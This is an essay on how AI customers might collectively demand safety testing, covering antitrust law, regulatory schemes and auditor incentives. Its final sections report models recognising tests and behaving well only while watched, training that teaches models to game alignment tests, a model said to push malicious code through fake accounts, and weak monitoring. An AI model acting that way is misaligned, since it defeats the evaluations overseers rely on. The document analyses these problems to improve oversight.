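The way a group writes its standard can also break the law, as in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The case involved the National Fire Protection Association, the same body that had little success standardizing fire-hose couplings. Its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law, approved steel tubing for electrical wiring. A manufacturer of plastic tubing proposed adding its product. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it lost by four votes. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

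The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the companies had taken over a private vote in which they had money at stake. The Court also said that any agreement on a product standard implies an agreement not to make or buy some products. Courts tolerate such agreements when experts judge the products on their merits and fair procedures keep companies with a stake in the result from biasing it. In a footnote, the Court warned that companies face stricter scrutiny for jointly enforcing a standard than for agreeing on one.

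Congress gave organisations that write standards some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must weigh the effects of their standards work on competition instead of condemning it outright, and an organisation that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of its participants, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so it would not cover members that boycotted a developer.

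The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach. A standards agreement normally causes no problem if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, everybody can obtain the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply with it. A joint refusal would fail the last condition. That wouldn't automatically make it illegal, but the companies would have to assess its effects on competition. The guidelines' example of a serious violation is a manufacturers' association setting a standard and pressing other companies not to sell products that don't meet it.

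### Advertisers who stopped buying from X

A recent dispute over advertising has tested some of these rules. The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, many advertisers left. On 6 August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Two days later GARM said it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

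The remaining defendants won at first. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that on 26 March Judge Jane Boyle found that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* quotes her ruling. She found that X had not alleged that a competitor organised the boycott to get its business, and she noted that GARM didn't buy advertising space and resell it. MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X* (2026) quotes her view that the advertisers had decided only that they "would not buy from X for their own advertising needs".

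GARM left decisions to its members, which may also have helped. Techdirt quotes an email in which GARM's leader told an advertiser that such choices were "completely within the sphere of each member".

X has appealed. Two of the outside briefs challenge Boyle's reasoning without relying on the politics of the case. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, they harm their trading partner directly, whether or not any of its competitors is involved. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, which supports neither side, says that Boyle conflated whether the boycott was unlawful with whether X's lost sales are the right kind of harm to sue over. It says they are, if the boycott was unlawful.

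The Justice Department took X's side in August (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). The federation has settled with X, Holt reported on 29 July (*X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands are still fighting the suit. They say X lost customers to competitors after Musk acquired it (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). If X wins the appeal, buyers that jointly refuse to buy from a seller could face a long lawsuit even when none of the seller's rivals took part.

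The advertising agencies have fared worse than the advertisers. On 15 April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which buy advertising space for clients. They alleged that the agencies had worked through GARM and another trade body to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". Websites that fell below it, including those carrying supposed misinformation, risked losing all advertising revenue. The FTC argued that agencies should compete to offer each client the best protection for its brand, and that the shared floor had ended that competition.

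All three agencies settled, and the court approved the orders. Havas settled later, and the FTC says that all six of the largest agencies are now under similar orders. No court tested the FTC's theory at trial, and WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the orders are weak evidence of what the law requires, though better evidence of what the current FTC is willing to challenge.

Enterprise buyers of AI resemble Mars, because they buy for their own use. Cloud distributors resemble the agencies, because they pass models on to their own customers and could compete on how carefully they vet those models. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed on one minimum test, the FTC could make much the same complaint, and Judge Boyle's ruling might not help them, because she relied partly on GARM not being a middleman. Google also develops rival models, so it might be the competitor that was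 missing from X's case.

The agencies' orders are mainly about politics, however. They restrict agreements about where to advertise alongside news and political commentary, and a test for help with biological weapons has nothing to do with that. A safety standard that also covered misinformation or political bias would be riskier. (There may be limits on what the government can do here. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* points out that courts have blocked some official investigations of Media Matters, a group drawn into the same fight, partly because they found signs of retaliation. How far the right to free speech protects ideological boycotts from government agencies remains open.)

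GARM shut down more than nineteen months before the judge dismissed the case against it. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Musk, concludes that the lawsuit didn't have to succeed in court to be effective, and that seems right. Musk also runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, so one of the developers that AI buyers might boycott belongs to someone who has already sued a group of former customers. A buyers' group would be wise to raise money for lawyers before it announces anything.

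### Refusing separately

The orders also list what the agencies may still do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media-buying business for ten years, allows the company to make ordinary business decisions alone and to follow a list of excluded publishers that a client has drawn up for itself. The company may not offer one client's politically based list to another.

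AI buyers can do the equivalent by each writing their own purchasing rule, as Microsoft has done. Several companies can have the same rule without breaking the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can't base a conspiracy claim only on companies behaving alike. But if a bank's rule takes effect once eleven other banks have adopted it, the rule amounts to a conditional pledge, and a judge would probably treat it as an agreement.

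Buyers could get closer to a common standard by relying on a published list. An independent organisation would test developers' compliance and publish the names of those that passed, and each buyer would decide for itself how to respond. This carries less legal risk than a pledge, but it still carries some. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), timber retailers circulated a list of wholesalers that sold directly to the public. No retailer had promised to avoid those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy because the retailers had no reason to circulate the list except to encourage each other to do so.

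Those retailers were trying to protect themselves from competition, and a safety list would have a better purpose. The legal risk would be lower still if the organisation published its criteria, let developers appeal, and kept cloud companies and rival developers from controlling the results.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Form | Does it stop free riding? | Legal risk in the US |
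|---|---|---|
| Pledge that binds once 12 have signed | Mostly, if 12 is the right number | High for cloud distributors, moderate to high for enterprise buyers |
| Independent list, with each buyer deciding alone | No, though buyers can see which developers passed | Low to moderate, depending on who controls the list |
| Open standards body whose standard nobody has to use | No | Low if the procedure is fair |
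| Each buyer's own purchasing rule | No | Very low |
| Government purchasing rule | Yes, among the agencies it covers | Very low under antitrust law |

Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, a procedure called a business review. The answer may be unfavorable, since the department has just supported X against its former advertisers.

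Free riding matters less when customers lose little by refusing an untested model. If a customer in the earlier example lost only 1 by switching to a tested model, instead of 5, it would need only a 1 in 8 chance of being the decisive twelfth customer to switch, and with 20 customers acting independently the chance could be that high. If the tested model were also worth 2 more to the customer, perhaps because its regulator would ask fewer questions, the customer would switch whatever the others did. So separate purchasing rules could work for a demand such as a published audit. But few companies will give up a model that their staff rely on every day unless others have promised to do the same, and that promise exposes them to a lawsuit.

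## Which standard the buyers would demand

A customer that will buy only audited models also has to say what the auditor should check. In 1995 there were two working discs, and the computer companies could ask for a single format. AI customers would have to choose among several schemes, most of which regulators or developers wrote for their own purposes, and the US government is producing more.

### Five schemes already in use

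"Loss of control" in this table means that a model acts against its developer's wishes in a way people can't easily stop.

| Scheme | Who writes it | What it covers | Who tests | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Each developer | Mainly biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and loss of control | The developer, sometimes with outside help | Whatever the developer has promised, usually extra safeguards or a delay |
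| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | The developer, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions | The Commission can demand changes and impose fines under the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, which leaves the details to each developer | Risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outsiders | A fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, misleading the public or failing to report |
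| US government testing | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Abilities that matter to national security | Government staff | No legal penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards committees | How a company manages AI | A certification firm that the company pays | No certificate |

All of these except government testing leave the pass mark largely to the developer. Under the EU code, developers define their own risk levels and say which they will accept. SB 53 requires them to publish the thresholds they use. A developer could therefore follow all four schemes with a lenient threshold, although the European Commission could object if it thought the threshold too lax.

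Each developer's framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each one, and describes the safeguards the developer will add when a model reaches it. But the frameworks define the thresholds differently, so customers can't easily compare them. In the version it published in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Customers could reduce OpenAI's incentive to use that clause by taking business away from the rival.

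The AI Act's penalties are far larger than California's. Its maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could be fined $1.5 billion, whereas California's $1 million is about ten minutes of its revenue. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost the developer $0.83 billion in profit. It would accept that delay to avoid the European fine if it thought it had more than a 55 per cent chance of paying the maximum. Any single Californian fine would be far too small to justify the delay.

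California's law, SB 53, is useful mainly for the information it makes public. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes it as leaving developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Customers anywhere can read what developers publish under SB 53, and can trust it slightly more than ordinary marketing because the law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

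### Government testers and the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre has no model to sell and can examine secret threats that private evaluators can't. But its staff need the developer's cooperation. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models.

The reviews may be less voluntary in practice than they look. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill forbidding developers to release an advanced model without government approval would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

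That makes the testers' independence important. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

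A tester that answers to politicians could go easy on a company they like, or fail the model of one they are fighting. There is no public evidence that CAISI has done either. But the administration spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, so customers would have some reason to doubt a bad result for Claude even if the testing was sound. A purchasing rule that accepted only CAISI's results would give the White House influence over which models companies buy.

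### The White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the signatories, drafted the White House accord. He discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft before a White House lunch, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The other signatories were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

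Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
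3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that hears from the internal teams and the auditors.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

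On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. By 31 December each is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place. Each company only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't require the six companies to adopt the same minimum standards.

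Microsoft and Amazon have apparently still not signed the American accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the September lunch, but the White House's December statement lists only the original six. It isn't clear why they stayed out. Both companies signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, which is backed by a law and large fines. Meta refused to sign the European code, but its chief executive later wrote the American accord.

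Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three big cloud distributors, are therefore in a poor position to demand that developers keep to the accord. Enterprise buyers could start by asking them to sign it, which would be easy for either company.

### SAFA, a regulator without a law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for advanced AI. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

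Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA and helps run it, but a government agency supervises it. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its livelihood.

The AI version soon lost its connection to government. TechCentral's *Meta to the AI industry* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg argued competition and legal liability already give developers reason to build safely. A draft executive order stalled after he and Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the original reporting. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes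 the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, since opposition from two such prominent executives could easily have weakened that support.

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, explain how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors.

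The working group was still discussing who should lead SAFA and whether it should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISSI lacked the resources to do all the testing new models need. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies had not yet approached everyone on their lists. If the same few people advise the developers, the government and the evaluators, it may be hard to find anyone independent to check their work.

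SAFA's membership is also a problem, because the working group didn't expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open-weight models, although the standards might apply to them later. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He has a point, because developers could write a test that costs them little but is expensive for their smaller rivals, much as the steel companies packed a meeting to keep plastic tubing out of the electrical code.

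Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a developer that fails its tests, or one that leaves. FINRA's power comes from a law that makes membership necessary, and SAFA would have no such law. Customers could partly make up for that by refusing to buy models that SAFA had not passed. But customers would then be enforcing rules that the developers had written, so they would want a say in the rules first.

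### Three bills in Congress

A law could make much of this unnecessary. By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

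| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive of the three |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Still a draft for comment |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model |

The FRONTIER Act has already changed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which Jay Obernolte sponsored and Trahan co-sponsored. That version required safety documents, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It was meant to replace differing state rules with one national standard.

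Some campaigners would object to any standard that came from the industry. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards and that audits be mandatory and independent.

It is hard to predict whether any of the bills will pass. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would never stifle the technology, and he could veto a bill he thought would stifle it.

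### Shopping for a friendly evaluator

Until Congress acts, each signatory of the accord will choose its own auditor. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a seller asks a certifier to vouch for its product to convince users that it is good. Some certifiers favour sellers and approve almost anything, while others favour users. Users know which are which, so a lenient certifier's approval persuades them less. The seller picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still get users to buy. A seller with an unpromising product needs a stricter certifier, and may also have to offer users a concession, such as a lower price.

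Here is a made-up AI version. Suppose a new model's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and neither the developer nor its customers know the score in advance. An evaluator passes every model that scores above its pass mark, and customers buy if the average passing model scores at least 70. With a pass mark of *t*, the average passing score is

(*t* + 100) / 2

which reaches 70 when *t* is 40. The developer could hire an evaluator with a pass mark of 80, but only 20 per cent of models would pass. It hires one with a pass mark of 40 instead, because 60 per cent pass and customers buy all of those. Some of the models they buy score barely above 40.

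If customers insisted on an average of 85, the developer would have to use an evaluator with a pass mark of 70. So customers can get stricter evaluations by being harder to convince, even if they don't choose the evaluator. The model also gives a reason to worry about well-regarded developers. If customers already believe that a developer's models score between 40 and 100, they expect an average of 70 without any test, and the developer can use an evaluator that passes everything.

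All this assumes that customers know how strict each evaluator is. Most AI customers don't, so a developer has little reason to pay for a strict one. A developer could also hire several evaluators and publish only the best result. If each evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that hires three has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

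Credit ratings are a warning because the companies that issued bonds also paid the agencies that rated them. The Council on Foreign Relations article says this arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only neutral funders pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the industry pays for shared testing equipment.

Customers could help fund audits with money that developers don't control. If the nearly 2,000 customers that pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year split the cost of a $50 million audit, each would pay about $25,000, at most about 2.5 per cent of its bill. Some would free ride, but the sum is small enough that others might pay anyway. Customers' money would not guarantee a good audit, though, because many customers want reassurance and would rather not hear that they have to stop using a model.

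### Nine requirements for AI

The computer companies' nine objectives of 1995 described what they wanted from a disc and left the engineering to the sellers. A similar list for AI might look like this, though the ratings are rough judgements:

| Requirement | Can customers measure it today? | Would it delay releases? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every developer runs the same core tests for biological, chemical and cyber abilities and for loss of control | Partly: tests exist, but developers have not agreed on a set | A little |
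| 2. The developer publishes its thresholds before it starts testing | Yes | No |
| 3. Outside evaluators test the model both without its safeguards and as customers will receive it | Yes | A little |
| 4. Outside evaluators get a minimum number of hours to attack the safeguards | Partly: anyone can count hours, but nobody knows how many are enough | Yes |
| 5. The evaluator comes from a list that developers and cloud companies don't control | Yes, once somebody draws up the list | No |
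| 6. The developer registers every outside evaluation before it begins and publishes a summary of every result | Yes | No |
| 7. The developer repeats the core tests after any major change to the model | Partly: "major" has no agreed meaning | A little |
| 8. Customers hear about serious safety incidents within 15 days | Partly: they can't time a report about an incident that stays secret | No |
| 9. If a model fails, the developer withholds or restricts it until it passes | Yes | Yes |

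"Yes" means the requirement is definite enough that someone with access could check it. The 15-day deadline comes from SB 53, which gives developers that long to report most critical incidents to the state.

The list leaves out what customers most want, a guarantee that the risk is low. Nobody can measure that risk yet. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, so testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Testers also often don't report how uncertain their results are.

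The requirements that customers can fully measure are mostly about procedure, and a developer could meet them all with badly designed tests. The requirements would still be useful, because a developer couldn't raise its threshold after seeing a bad score if it had published the threshold in advance, or hide failed evaluations if it had registered every evaluation.

Published thresholds, an independent list of evaluators and a public register would cost developers little and delay nothing. Customers could probably get those with the leverage they already have. Longer test attacks on the safeguards and a rule that a failed model stays off the market could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers would most resist these two requirements, which are also the most likely to prevent harm.

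Customers would also need to be careful about what they left out of their demands, as the DVD's separate patent licences showed. If AI customers asked for an independent audit but forgot the register, developers might keep hiring auditors until one was satisfied.

### One standard, or several that count

Customers could agree on mutual recognition instead of picking a single scheme. A customer who prefers one scheme would then also accept a pass under the others, so a developer could use the evaluation it did for Europe to satisfy a bank in New York.

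Mutual recognition would save as much testing as a single standard. Suppose there are five developers and three schemes, and each scheme has customers who insist on it. The developers then need 15 evaluations for every round of new models, but only five under either a single standard or mutual recognition. With mutual recognition, though, customers still couldn't compare a model that passed one scheme with a model that passed another. And unless the schemes were about equally strict, every developer could choose the most lenient one, and the other two would accept its result.

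A single standard increases the risk of lock-in, where everyone is stuck with an early choice because coordinating a change is too much trouble. That was tolerable for the DVD because a disc format can be useful for decades. A biology quiz that separates safe models from dangerous ones today may be useless in a year, once every model gets nearly all the answers right. Customers could reduce the problem by standardising the procedure, letting evaluators replace the questions, and setting a date on which the whole standard expires unless renewed.

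Shared blind spots are a more complicated problem. Suppose that five developers each have a model with the same hidden flaw, and any given test has a 20 per cent chance of missing it:

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one flawed model passes | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five take the same test | 20% | 20% |
| Each takes a different test | 67% | 0.03% |
| All five take the same two different tests | 4% | 4% |

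On average one flawed model gets through in each of the first two rows. If all five take the same test, they pass or fail together. With a different test for each developer, it is very unlikely that all five get through, but much more likely that at least one does. Different tests are therefore the better protection if the danger comes from many models failing at once, for example because every bank relies on them. They are worse if a single bad model is enough to cause a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

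The third row does well on both counts because a flaw has to get past two tests. That favours a common core of tests plus at least one more of a different design. But the 4 per cent figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the tests fail independently. The same small group of experts may well write both, and a model that can recognise one test may recognise the other.

### What customers could add

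Governments and developers are already doing much of what AI customers would ask for. Most of the leading American developers publish safety frameworks, submit models to government testers and have promised to hire auditors. Customers who asked only for "independent safety audits" would be asking six companies to do what they have already agreed to do.

The accord most clearly lacks a penalty for ignoring it. A developer that hires a weak auditor, or none, faces only embarrassment. Even a few large customers could change that by refusing to renew contracts until they had seen the audit. Their pressure would help enforce the accord, as compulsory membership helps FINRA enforce its rules, though less reliably, because a developer can stay in business without some customers.

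Customers could also ask for results they can compare across models. They need these more than governments do, because a customer is choosing between several models, while an official deciding whether to block a model looks at one at a time. Customers could also ask for documents that already exist. Developers that signed the European code have to give the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most advanced models, and a customer might reasonably ask for a version with the dangerous details removed.

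Customers would have much less influence over a developer that doesn't depend on them. Meta uses its models mainly in its own social networks, and it has been the most reluctant of the large American developers to accept outside rules. Government testers, advertisers or a new law would be more likely than a group of banks to get Meta to accept a standard.

A private standard could also do harm by making a law seem unnecessary. If customers announced that they were satisfied with SAFA's tests, legislators who opposed the three bills could quote them. But private standards often become law, as the fire association's electrical code did in many states, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". A new regulator could start from a standard that customers had already tried out. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how strict the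 standard was. Customers could reduce the risk by publicly supporting legislation while they made their demands.

If one of the three bills passed, the new regulator would choose the tests, and customers would have little role beyond reading the results. Otherwise, the documents that developers are now writing would matter more. If customers sent the accord's signatories a list of requirements before the December and January deadlines, the developers could respond by changing drafts, which is much easier than replacing a system their staff already use.

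## Whether buyers could tell that the standard was met

An engineer could test a DVD against the specification by counting its errors, and an engineer at a rival company would get much the same count.

A customer that demanded safety testing from an AI developer would receive a document. The customer could check that the developer had published its thresholds before the results and that the evaluator came from an approved list, but could not easily check whether the evaluator had done a good job. Years of using the model might not show this either.

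### Goods that buyers can't judge by using them

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the fit of a dress, from qualities that show up only in use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added "credence qualities", which are hard to judge even after the purchase. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and so has to trust the surgeon, who recommended the operation and was paid for it.

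Buyers learn whether a disc plays by using it, just as they learn how tuna tastes by eating it. Whether an AI model would help somebody culture a virus is more like whether an appendix needed to come out, which the patient can't judge even after the operation. A bank that has used Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, for a year knows how well it summarises loan files, but nobody there has asked it about viruses. Nor would the lack of a disaster tell the bank much. If an unsafe model had a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to one, the bank would still see an uneventful year 99 times out of 100, compared with every time for a safe model. Even after a disaster, investigators might never find out which model the culprit had used.

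Darby and Karni expected repeat business to discourage cheating, because a repairman loses his regular customers if they catch him. This works poorly when customers rarely catch cheating.

Buyers who can't judge a product themselves usually rely on a certificate from someone who knows more, but this helps only if they can tell a strict certificate from a weak one. Suppose that when they can, a strict certificate brings a developer extra sales worth 100 and costs it 70, mostly through delay, while a weak one brings 20 and costs 10. The developer then gains 30 from the strict certificate and 10 from the weak one, so it chooses the strict one.

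If customers can't tell strict certificates from weak ones, and half are strict, each kind brings in 60, the average. A developer then loses 10 on a strict certificate and earns 50 on a weak one. Developers give up on strict certificates, and once customers realise this, a certificate brings in only 20. A weak one still earns 10, so every developer gets one and customers know little more than before. (In 1970, George Akerlof described a similar decline in the used-car market.) Starting with only strict certificates wouldn't prevent this, because the first developer to switch quietly to a weak one would earn 90 instead of 30.

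### How much a pass tells a customer

Even an honest evaluator's certificate is only as good as the test behind it. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are unsafe, and that a test catches 60 per cent of the unsafe ones but also wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, and 40 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. The chance that a model is unsafe, given that it passed, is

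40 / (40 + 855) = 4.5 per cent

So the test roughly halves the risk. Now suppose that some unsafe models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that it catches only 30 per cent of them:

| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 60% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 40 | 70 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 4.5% | 7.6% |
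| Chance that a model that failed is unsafe | 57% | 40% |

With the weaker test, a pass lowers the risk only from 10 per cent to 7.6. A failure also becomes less convincing, since most models that fail are now safe. A developer that called its failure unfair would be right more often than not, which would make it harder for customers to keep refusing.

The test would have to catch about 91 per cent of unsafe models to lower the risk after a pass to 1 per cent. A second, independent test as good as the first would lower the risk to 1.9 per cent. But if the 40 unsafe models that passed the first test also recognised the second, the second test would remove only safe models, and the risk after two passes would be 4.7 per cent, slightly higher than after one.

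Nobody knows the true catch rate for today's tests, but there is good reason to worry that models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

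Evaluators can also agree on a result but disagree about the reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found that newer models had behaved better in one of the institute's evaluations, but they differed over whether this was because of better training or because the models had noticed that they were in a test. A customer couldn't tell which from the score, but would need to know, because in the first case the newer models are safer and in the second they may only be better at spotting tests.

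Training can also spoil a test by teaching models to game it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that developers report how their models do on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

Customers would struggle to notice a drop in the catch rate from experience. Suppose they buy 20 models that have passed and discover every unsafe one within a year, which is a generous assumption because real unsafe models may never be discovered. The chance that none of the 20 turns out to be unsafe is 40 per cent with the better test and 21 per cent with the worse one. So a year without any trouble would be only weak evidence that customers had the better test.

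### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

A customer can at least read an outside expert's review of a developer's argument. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but customers may find its conclusions hard to turn into a pass or a fail.

The August risk report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the damage. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so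 not an outside evaluator.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that case on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access Anthropic had announced five days earlier. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

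METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

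A customer that heard only "METR agrees the risk is low" would miss most of this. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities will get weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing goes wrong with the safeguards. METR's doubt about the methods also applies to the catch rate, the share of unsafe models that fail the test. If the test in the earlier example failed only 5 per cent of unsafe models, the same share as among safe ones, a pass would leave the risk unchanged at 10 per cent.

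METR had previously judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim rested partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

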